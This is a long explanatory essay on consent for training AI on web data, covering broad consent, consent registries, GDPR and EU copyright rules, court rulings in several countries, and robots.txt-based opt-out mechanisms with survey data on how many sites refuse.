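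Medicine has used open-ended consent for years. Biobanks store tissue samples and health records for future studies, most of which nobody has designed when the donor signs up. Under broad consent, donors agree once to a general range of research. The Common Rule, the US regulation on federally funded research with human subjects, now allows this. According to Froomkin (2018), in *Big Data*, researchers must describe in general terms the types of research and institutions that may use the material. They must also say enough for a reasonable person to realize they might have refused some of the studies had they known about them. The permission can last indefinitely.

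Froomkin, a law professor, thinks that this "makes a mockery of informed consent". His main objection is that researchers who look for unexpected patterns do not know what they will find, so neither they nor the people consenting have the knowledge that informed consent requires. He suggests that consent should at least expire. Dynamic consent goes further. The biobank tells donors about new projects, usually through an online account, and lets them change their choices as the research develops. This restores much of the missing foresight, but it gives donors more messages to read and risks many of them no longer answering.

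Broad consent is easier to defend when there are other safeguards. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a patient signs a research form only after experts and review boards have considered whether the benefits justify the risks. Patients also know there are limits to what anyone may ask of them. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million volunteers, asks for broad consent, but researchers have to apply for access and may use the samples and data only for health-related research in the public interest. A donor therefore trusts an institution with published rules and doesn't have to predict each study.

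Training on web data has no close equivalent to medicine's system of broad consent and independent review. Nobody asked the people in the data for broad consent, and no independent board decides whether a training run is worth the risks to them. The nearest thing is a developer's usage policy, which may forbid customers to impersonate or profile people. But the developer writes the policy, can change it, and owes the people in the training data no explanation. Even in medicine, general-purpose models are making this system harder to maintain. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), which covers large models trained on brain recordings, describes existing consent terms that range from narrow restrictions to agreement to any "future research on health and disease", sometimes including commercial use.

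The CNIL accepts less precise purposes for scientific research, and a commercial developer might call its work research. Outside publicly funded bodies, however, the CNIL expects a project to be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and reproducible or transferable by others. A company that keeps its training data and methods secret would have trouble meeting the last criterion.

These problems don't rule out valid consent to general-purpose training. A platform with user accounts could ask its users, describe the model's capabilities and main risks in a few sentences, accept limits that an outside body enforces, and ask again when its plans change. That would let users foresee the kind of use, at least for their own writing. It would still leave out the brother, who has no account. A later refusal would help only if the developer could act on it, which is difficult once a model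 exists. A scraper could do none of this because it cannot reach the forum's members.

### Asking at the point of use

Another way around the problem is to check for permission once the use is known. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose doing this each time someone asks a model to generate something. They are employed by Sony AI, whose parent company owns one of the world's largest music businesses, and they focus on creative work. They object that consent at training is all or nothing, because an artist must either permanently allow every future use or miss out on uses she might welcome. They add that once a model has been trained, the developer can train the next one on synthetic data and no longer needs her work.

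In this design, one AI agent reads the user's request and identifies any particular work or person it refers to. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, a database where rightholders record what they allow, and checks the request against their conditions. The model generates the output only if the conditions are met. The system treats anyone not in the registry as having refused. Rightholders can set time limits, change their minds and see who has asked for their work, and the system logs each use so that they can be paid.

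Hutiri and colleagues illustrate this with a request to sing "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes, who has in reality allowed some uses of her voice through a pilot scheme. The registry has no entry for the song, and its entry for Grimes allows her voice on a user's own original material but not on someone else's song. The system refuses the request and suggests one it would allow, in which the user uploads their own recording and lyrics. Grimes could set conditions that covered the original request without having to foresee it.

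Economic theory offers some support for giving people a choice over how data is used. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a retailer that passes one customer's record to an insurer, which then changes the prices it offers to similar customers. Some lose a discount and others gain one. In one of Sun's examples, one customer loses about 0.16 and another gains about 0.50, so free use of the record produces a net gain of about 0.35, while a ban produces none. If each customer can veto the record's use in setting her own price, the customer who would lose refuses, and the other still gains 0.50. Sun finds that this right always does at least as well as free use or a ban. The veto has to be legally binding because the insurer profits from using the record either way. The model isn't about AI training, and it assumes that customers can tell whether the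 use will help or hurt them. Still, it suggests that a say over how data is used can be worthwhile even for people who had no say over its disclosure.

The music proposal would be harder to build than its example suggests. The first agent must recognise references that users misspell or only hint at, such as "the singer from that Bond film". The registry needs an operator whom both rightholders and AI companies trust, and rules for countries with different laws. It also needs a way to settle conflicts, since a song's singer, songwriter, producer and label may want different things. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could check permissions or how well it would resist users who try to trick it. The check also works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it, and anyone who downloads a model's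 weights can run it without the registry.

Many people would get little from the scheme even if it worked. A request for "an anime style" doesn't refer to a particular artist, so there is nobody to ask, although thousands of illustrators may have contributed to the result. Users name famous artists more often than obscure ones, so the payments would go mostly to people who are already successful. Folk songs may belong to a community and have no single owner who could register them. Some artists oppose any use of AI in their field, and finer control over its use wouldn't address their objection.

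The scheme would do least for the people who wrote most of the web. When a model helps someone word a difficult email to a relative who drinks, it may draw on what it learned from the sister's forum, but the request names neither her nor the forum, so there is nothing to look up in the registry. Her brother could in principle benefit from a rule that blocks requests about anyone who hasn't registered. But that rule would also block questions about politicians who hadn't registered, so it would need an exception for public figures, and someone would have to decide who counts as one.

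Hutiri and colleagues present their system as an addition to consent at training, not a substitute for it. By the time a user types a request, the developer has already copied the work and trained on it, and whether the developer needed permission for that is a separate question.

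## When the law asks for permission to train

In most countries, a developer can train a model on public web pages without asking anyone. Where the law gives people a say, this is mostly a right to refuse, and in some places a refusal has no legal effect. Personal data and copyright have different rules, so the brother and the sister are in different legal positions even though they appear in the same post.

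### Legitimate interests

The GDPR forbids any use of personal data without a legal basis, and consent is one of the six it lists. Developers who scrape the web generally rely on legitimate interests instead, which lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effects on the people concerned.

In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how the legal basis of legitimate interest applies to AI models. The opinion leaves regulators to judge each case by a three-step test of interest, necessity and balance, rather than approving or prohibiting training on scraped data.

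The developer's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Few developers will fail this test. The EDPB gives the example of building a chatbot to assist users, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can qualify.

Necessity is harder to establish, because the developer has to show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. It can reasonably say that a general-purpose model needs text from all over the web, but the model doesn't need the brother's name, town and employer to learn how families talk about relapse. Filters can remove personal information, but running them over billions of web pages would be expensive and they would miss a good deal. The UK's ICO puts particular weight on this step. After its 2024 consultation, it concluded that legitimate interests was the only basis available for training generative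 models on scraped personal data. But it did not accept that developers always need to scrape, since publishers could collect data openly and license it to them. It expects developers to show why such alternatives would not work.

Most disputes will probably depend on the balance between the developer's interest and the rights of the people in the data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider how sensitive the data is, how its use could affect people, and whether they could reasonably expect that use. The sister chose to post in public, so she has a weaker case here than her brother.

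Safeguards can change the result. The EDPB suggests leaving out websites that carry particular risks, not scraping sites that refuse it, and letting people object before collection begins. A developer that took everything would have a weak case, but skipping health forums and stripping out names would give it a good one, even against the brother.

The legitimate interest test stops some scrapers. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web to build a face-search engine for police, and several European regulators rejected its claim to a legitimate interest. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. However, Clearview's whole purpose was to identify people, which is not usually the purpose of a language model.

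### Sensitive data and the Cologne ruling

Using health data requires more than a legitimate interest. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of information about health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply if the sister had written about her own drinking, but it can't cover what she wrote about her brother's. A strict reading of Article 9 would make almost any large scrape unlawful, because no filter catches every mention of an illness.

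The Higher Regional Court in Cologne faced this problem in May 2025, when a German consumer association asked it to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. The judges refused, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would work as well. They also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included the objection form and a promise to leave names, email addresses and postal addresses out of the training data.

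For sensitive details about third parties, the judges reasoned that the ban takes effect only once the person asks the company to remove the information. They drew on EU case law about search engines, which could not operate if Article 9 applied from the start to every page they index. On this approach, Article 9 gives the brother very little protection until he finds the post and complains, at which point it applies in full. The court ruled in urgent proceedings after a quick examination, so judges in a full trial could still decide differently.

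### The right to object

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object when an organisation uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. They must give reasons that relate to their particular situation, and the organisation may carry on if it has compelling grounds that override those reasons. Only objections to direct marketing are absolute. The EDPB counts an unconditional opt-out, like the one Meta offered its users, as a safeguard that helps a developer pass the balancing test.

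The right is awkward to use against a scraper. Suppose the brother does learn about the post and writes to a developer. An organisation that cannot identify someone in its data need not act on most requests until that person supplies enough information to be found. He would have to send his full name and the address of the post, which would give the developer a clearer record of him than it had before.

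If the developer finds the post, it can leave it out of the next training run. Its duties for a model it has already trained depend partly on whether that model still contains personal data. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If the model meets that standard, the GDPR no longer applies to it.

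### Article 88c

In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR to confirm that developers and operators of AI can rely on legitimate interests. The proposal keeps the balancing test and adds safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a second change would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that developers did not want in their training sets but cannot fully avoid. This would settle in legislation a problem that the Cologne judges handled by interpretation.

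The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, first rejected the idea and then adopted it. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This was a tougher position than that of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions. In February both had supported the article provided that it came with safeguards, as Agence Europe noted. In June the governments still seemed set to leave the matter to explanatory passages and EDPB guidance, judging by a draft discussed in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

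By October the governments had reversed course. They agreed their negotiating position on the 21st, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The article is now numbered 88bis. It would let developers process personal data for an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests, without needing consent, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

People disagree about how much this would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". His group reads the text as presuming that an AI company's interest always prevails, even when the data comes from people who were never its customers or from posts that are decades old. The Council added references to the right to object and to the general duty to comply with the GDPR, but noyb notes that both would apply anyway. The law firm Osborne Clarke,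 in *Digital Regulation*, describes the Commission's original proposals as a clarification rather than a fundamental reversal of policy. Cornelißen likewise notes that companies already often rely on legitimate interests for training, although lawyers dispute whether they may.

The article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains the balancing test, so a regulator could probably still find that the brother's privacy outweighs a developer's interest. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is harder to answer. The right to object in Article 21 is conditional, and the Commission had proposed an unconditional one.

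None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, Cornelißen reports, and the institutions must then agree on a text. In early October the positions of Parliament's political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

### The EU's copyright exception

The sister's claim to her own sentences falls under copyright law instead. Normally, anyone who copies a work needs the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive removes that requirement for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The copier must have lawful access to the work, and may keep copies for as long as the mining requires.

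The exception doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the right, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. The directive makes the sister's consent unnecessary unless she objects in time, so she has not consented by saying nothing. A reservation she makes today probably doesn't affect a copy that someone lawfully made five years ago. Rightholders cannot opt out of the separate exception for research organisations in Article 3 of the directive.

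Lawyers disagree about whether the 2019 drafters of Article 4 meant it to cover generative AI. Critics say that mining extracts facts and patterns from works, while training also captures authors' expression in order to produce more of it. The AI Act, however, treats the exception as relevant by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. One of its recitals extends this duty to training anywhere in the world, though recitals are not binding.

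A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into specific commitments. Signatories agree not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, to obey robots.txt, and to give rightholders a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign still have the legal duty but must show compliance another way.

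### How courts have read the exception

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, the non-profit that made the LAION-5B dataset. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. It used software to check that the image matched its caption, then added the image's web address and caption to the dataset, which has nearly six billion entries but does not contain the photographs themselves.

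The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed his claim in December 2025. According to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, an online case summary, the judges held that LAION could rely on the research exception because it is a non-commercial association that does AI research. The agency's prohibition therefore could not help him. The result is uncomfortable for supporters of opt-outs, since companies can train commercial models on a dataset that a non-profit collected under an exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of. Those companies still need their own legal ground to download the images.

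The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report, describes the hearing on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that downloading the photograph was an act of copying, leaving the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption was not data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, because the comparison produced new information about whether the two matched. The judges are due to announce a decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and may refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

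That court already has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over how its chatbot Gemini used the company's articles. In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommends that they decline to answer the two questions about training. He reasons that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on these articles, and that the publishers' special right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he adds for completeness that the mining exception, as a general rule, allows developers to train language models on protected works.

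The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) is the most authoritative statement so far in favour of training under Article 4, but it is only advisory, and the judges will rule later. If they accept that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not address training at all. Szpunar also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional.

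Szpunar is stricter about what chatbots do after training. When a user asks a question, Gemini can fetch a news article and use it to write the answer. Szpunar thinks this may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got past a technical barrier such as a paywall. It may also infringe that right if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, though restating the facts is allowed.

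In November 2025, a Munich court took a narrower view of the exception in a dispute over song lyrics. It held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not the copying that occurs when a model memorises works during training. An appeal is pending. If this reading prevails, a developer that has respected every reservation could still need permission from rightholders whose works its model has memorised.

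### Copyright outside the EU

| Jurisdiction | Rule on copying for commercial training | Effect of a rightholder's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed with lawful access | Blocks the copying if made in time |
| Japan | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the rightholder | Generally none |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access | None, and contracts can't override the rule |
| United States | Allowed if it is fair use | None if the use is fair |
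| India | Allowed as fair dealing under an interim ruling, now on appeal | None if the ruling stands |
| United Kingdom | No exception | Not needed, because copying requires a licence |
| Australia | No exception | Not needed, because copying requires a licence |

American copyright law has no special rule on training. Courts apply the general doctrine of fair use, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. The rightholder's consent is not one of these factors.

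In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models within days of each other. One of them, William Alsup, found in a case that authors brought against Anthropic that training on their books was fair use. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also produce competitors. He ruled separately on how the company had acquired the books. Buying printed books and scanning them was fair use, but downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled that part of the case.

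Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, but only because the authors in his case offered too little evidence of harm. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a child who learns to write does not produce millions of competing works. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful if rightholders could prove that models flood the market with substitutes. In February 2025, a third judge had rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that used a competitor's legal summaries to train its own search tool, though that tool did not generate text. These are all trial court rulings, which do not bind other courts.

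The sister would probably lose under either San Francisco judge's approach. Her post was free to read, so nobody pirated it, and it has no market to harm. The crime novelist who refuses to license her books has a better chance with Chhabria than with Alsup. The brother has few options in the US, which has no general federal privacy law. Even California's privacy act excludes much publicly available information, including details that someone shared with another person without restricting the audience. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers what the brother told his sister.

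The UK's existing exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception for commercial training, with an opt-out like the EU's. Of the respondents to its online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the proposal. They were not a representative sample, since authors and artists had campaigned hard against the plan. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

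A consent rule in one country may mainly affect where developers train their models. In the English courts, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model itself was not an infringing copy.

German judges have been less willing to treat the location of training as decisive. In July 2026, the regional court in Munich barred the American music generator Suno from copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth for training, even on US territory, without the consent of the collecting society that had sued it (LG München I, 2026). The society had published a reservation on its website, and Suno had extracted the recordings from YouTube by getting round a technical protection measure, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat ordinary web pages.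 But it suggests that developers who train abroad can still lose in a European court.

In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training on its reports. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI while the case continues, and found that storing ANI's work does not infringe its copyright (Prasad, 2026, *'OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement'*). Justice Amit Bansal held that training falls under "fair dealing" (Kishor, 2026, *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*). He also reasoned that developing language models would become economically unviable if it required licences from many sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). His view conflicts with a government white paper that had recommended compulsory licences.

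ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing and not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). Fair use is open-ended, while India's fair dealing covers a short list of purposes: private use including research, criticism or review, and reporting on current events. It is at least doubtful that a company training a commercial product is doing private research. The order is only interim, so it could change at trial even if it survives the appeal.

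### Is consent unworkable, or has the burden moved?

These rules may reflect a view among lawmakers and judges that consent is unworkable at this scale. The Delhi judge came close to saying so. The ICO's conclusion that legitimate interests is the only available basis supports this reading, as does the Cologne court's comparison with search engines. The law has never required consent for everything people do with others' words and lives. Journalists write about people who would rather they didn't, and search engines index pages without permission. Even if a use has large public benefits and does little harm to each person, a consent rule would prevent it when asking everyone is too difficult.

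A less charitable reading is that the law has shifted the work of asking from developers to the people who object. Under EU copyright law, rightholders who object must learn that they can reserve their rights and then publish a machine-readable reservation. Under the GDPR as the Cologne judges read it, a man whose sister wrote about his drinking has to find the post and ask for its removal. Suppose 30 developers scrape the web and objecting to each takes 20 minutes. Each objector then spends ten hours, and a million objectors spend ten million hours. A developer knows what it collects and can build a filter once. If the burden should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most easily, it should often fall on the developer, for instance through a duty to strip out names or skip certain kinds of site.

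Both accounts are partly right, and the balance between them depends on who holds the data. Consent is unworkable for a scraper that would have to identify the brother to ask him. Meta, however, could have asked its EU users for consent in the messages it sent them. Few users in noyb's survey wanted Meta to have their data, so an opt-in would probably have left the company with little to train on. The Cologne judges could reasonably conclude that no milder method would have worked as well for Meta, but consent was unsuitable there because most users were likely to refuse.

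## How websites refuse AI training, and who makes that choice

Under EU copyright law, a rightholder who doesn't want developers to train on a web page has to refuse in a form that machines can read. The refusal usually goes into robots.txt, which the site operator controls. Operators can also refuse in their terms of service, or keep crawlers out with paywalls and filters, as Nottingham and Krishnan (2025) note in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting of internet engineers. Robots.txt works only if the crawler reads the file and complies, while a filter works without the crawler's cooperation but only against crawlers that the operator can recognise.

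### How robots.txt works

Suppose the forum company publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /stories/
Allow: /stories/recipes/
```

The file has two groups of rules. Each group starts with a User-agent line that names the crawler it applies to, and an asterisk stands for every crawler without its own group. Disallow lines list the parts of the site that the crawler should not visit, and Allow lines make exceptions. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data.

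Websites have used such files since the mid-1990s, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set out how crawlers should read them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi et al., 2026) summarises the rules. A crawler with its own group follows that group and ignores the group marked with an asterisk. If two rules in a group match the same page, the longer one applies. GPTBot may therefore copy the lentil soup recipe at /stories/recipes/ but not the sister's post about her brother elsewhere in /stories/. It may also copy the member profiles, because its own group doesn't mention them. An operator who wanted to keep GPTBot out of both sections would have to repeat the /members/ rule in GPTBot's group.

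This robots.txt file has no group for Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, so ClaudeBot follows the asterisk rules. Those rules bar it from the profiles but allow it to copy the sister's post. They would also allow a new company's crawler to copy the post.

The original protocol's rules cover whether a crawler may fetch a page, not what the crawler's owner does with the copy. An operator had no way to ask Google to show a page in search results but not use it to train AI models, because the same crawler, Googlebot, fetched pages for both.

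AI companies have added separate names for different uses of web pages, so that a website operator can refuse training without refusing the other uses. OpenAI now has one crawler name for training, another for search, and a third for pages that a user asks ChatGPT to open. Anthropic has a similar set. Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. An operator who disallows it keeps the site's pages out of Gemini's training data, while Googlebot continues to fetch them. Google's *An update on web publisher controls* presented this as a way for publishers to choose whether to help improve its AI.

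Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* (2023) gave a new meaning to two older page tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE. Microsoft said it might use the content of pages with neither tag for training.

Google has defended robots.txt at the World Intellectual Property Organization as simple, scalable and familiar to publishers, and pointed out that anyone can check what a site's operator has asked for. All of that is true, but an operator who wants to refuse every developer has to know and list each one by name, and keep the list up to date.

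### Refusing a use instead of a crawler

Several newer schemes let the operator refuse training itself. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium finished one of them, the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, in 2024. The operator publishes a small file listing the reserved parts of the site, or attaches the reservation to individual pages, and can add a link to licensing terms. TDMRep fits the EU rule closely, but hardly anyone uses it. In October 2026, Lawenda surveyed 3.4 million websites in five EU countries and found TDMRep files with a refusal on between 1 and 173 sites per country.

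Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. An operator adds a line to robots.txt such as this:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Another signal, ai-input, covers pages that an AI system reads while it answers a question. Operators can omit any signal, and according to Cloudflare "the absence of a signal conveys no meaning". Cloudflare treats silence more carefully than Microsoft did in 2023, but a developer still has to decide whether to train on a page that has no signal.

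The IETF started a working group on AI preferences in early 2025, partly in response to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The group has adopted two drafts: *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defines the uses that someone can allow or disallow, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) specifies where to state those preferences. To refuse training, a website operator would write "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or have the server send the same text with each page.

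The group has been slow to agree on definitions. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), by the director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, reports that members have almost settled what counts as AI training and have provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. They still disagree about uses after training, such as fetching a news article to answer a user's question.

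Content Signals and the IETF's line are both new kinds of line in robots.txt, and Google's software for reading these files skips lines it doesn't recognise. Until AI companies update their crawlers, an operator gains nothing by adding either one.

### The proposal of 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that needs no new kind of line. The operator writes an ordinary group of rules, but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

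```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /recipes/
```

With these three lines, the forum would opt everything except its recipes out of training by every company that honours the draft. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that rules for the asterisk never count as a training preference, so even a site that turns away all crawlers has not stated one. Sasson also explains that the entry has no effect on crawling. A company that honours it may still fetch the sister's post, but must then leave it out of its training data. Operators who want to keep the crawlers away must still name them.

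Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support for the opt-out on the same day, and Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun work on it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) lists their timetables. Meta has made no commitment, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), although a spokesman said that it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

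| Company | When it will honour the entry | How it treats other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate setting for use in AI answers, which allows it by default |
| Google | Early 2027 | Applies a refusal to Gemini's use of web pages in answers as well |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing controls by crawler name |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has started | No change announced |
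| Meta | No commitment | No change announced |

These differences affect what a site loses by refusing training. Google will treat the new entry as a block on Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding (giving a model web pages to draw on while it answers). According to Sasson, Google documents no way to refuse one and allow the other, so a newspaper that refuses training will also disappear from the sources the Gemini app uses. Its place in ordinary search results won't change. A separate switch controls whether it appears in the AI features of Google Search, and Google says this switch doesn't affect training.

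Microsoft lets operators refuse training and still appear in its chatbot's answers, but it is retiring the tags it offered in 2023. From 1 March 2027, NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE will no longer work as refusals of AI use. An operator who added them in 2023 and doesn't follow the trade press will lose that refusal even if they still object. An operator who does follow the news can also lose it by accident, because Microsoft will ignore all of a site's old tags as soon as it finds a new preference anywhere on the site.

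The proposal has no official standing at the IETF. Cooper says anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit over 1,000 a year. The working group had not considered this one when the companies announced their support, and it may adopt the draft, merge it with its own or do neither. Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, called this "the antithesis" of how standards should develop. Cooper thinks the lack of official standing may not matter, because a signal that four of the largest AI companies read could become the standard in practice.

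She is more critical of what the draft leaves out. It uses the working group's definition of training but has no equivalent entry for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market and could have given publishers a simple way to allow search while refusing training. The draft also doesn't cover retrieval, where a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question. Many publishers now worry more about retrieval than training, because a reader who gets today's news from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site.

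Springer also objects that training remains the default unless a publisher opts out. Under Kelley's draft, a file without the entry expresses no preference, which is formally different from agreement. The difference has little effect if developers treat pages without a preference as available, as Microsoft said in 2023 that it would. A supporter could fairly answer that a technical format can't change the law, which in the EU allows training until the rightholder objects. The new entry at least lets publishers refuse with a few lines instead of a growing list of names. OpenAI gives this as its main reason for joining in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

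Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent websites, called the entry "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. The entry concerns how a page is used, no matter who fetched it, so a developer that takes the sister's post from Common Crawl's archive would have to check the forum's preference separately. It is also unclear whether developers obey the refusals they do read.

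### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of refusals before the current tools. It audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used an internet archive to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service for each month from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely blocked the crawler of at least one of seven organisations, five of them AI developers.

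In mid-2023, such sites had supplied about 1% of the text in the three datasets. By April 2024, their share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it had risen in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites, forums and social media led the increase. Among the largest news sources, the share of text from sites with a complete block rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

Operators refused some developers more often than others. Among C4's largest sources, sites that supplied 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI name and 4.1% for Meta. Some operators may have had reasons to treat OpenAI differently, but more likely they had heard of ChatGPT and copied the name of OpenAI's crawler into their robots.txt files. If so, many of the gaps are oversights, which is the best argument for a single entry that covers every company.

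Longpre and colleagues also found that sites' terms of service and robots.txt files often contradicted each other. Sites with some restriction in their terms supplied 45% to 55% of the text in the three datasets, a far higher share than robots.txt restricted. Many of these terms ban crawling or commercial use in general, and few mentioned AI before 2024. Lawenda searched for clauses that specifically refuse data mining or AI training and found them on fewer than one site in a thousand.

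Image datasets have the same problem, and their notices can appear in more places. Lee and Hong estimate that about 122 million English-language items in DataComp carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the image file's metadata. Few items had a notice in more than one of these places, so a developer who searched only captions would miss most of these items. They also checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106 (11%). Watermark-detection software did poorly on these images, mainly because it mistook ordinary text in the picture for a watermark.

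They then read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most English-language images. Sixty per cent of the images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. None of these signs is quite a refusal of AI training. A photographer who adds a copyright notice claims ownership, and may have no view on AI. But it is hard to interpret a watermark as permission to use the picture.

The robots.txt files of the same domains show that a site can refuse too late. DataComp took its links from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, yet Lee and Hong found that many of these domains now block Common Crawl's crawler. They suspect that the operators added the block after the crawl. Anyone who downloads DataComp today still fetches the pictures from those sites, usually with software that doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so the new rules don't apply to it.

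Most websites are neither news publishers nor large image hosts, and few of these sites refuse AI training. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 named no AI crawler. Only 18 blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those did not block AI search crawlers. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and startups want customers to find them, so these sites are probably more open to AI crawlers than most.

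### Who writes the refusal

Lawenda's survey is the first systematic study of who set each refusal. In October 2026, he visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent Common Crawl crawls, reaching 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it used Content Signals, TDMRep, a tag against AI or a written statement to refuse training. Blocks on all crawlers didn't count because they aren't specific to AI.

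Of these sites, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. All five countries have the same EU rule. Lawenda compared the text of the files with the templates of companies that provide websites, and attributed the variation to default settings rather than to Czechs objecting more to AI training than Germans do. A template that refuses by default accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

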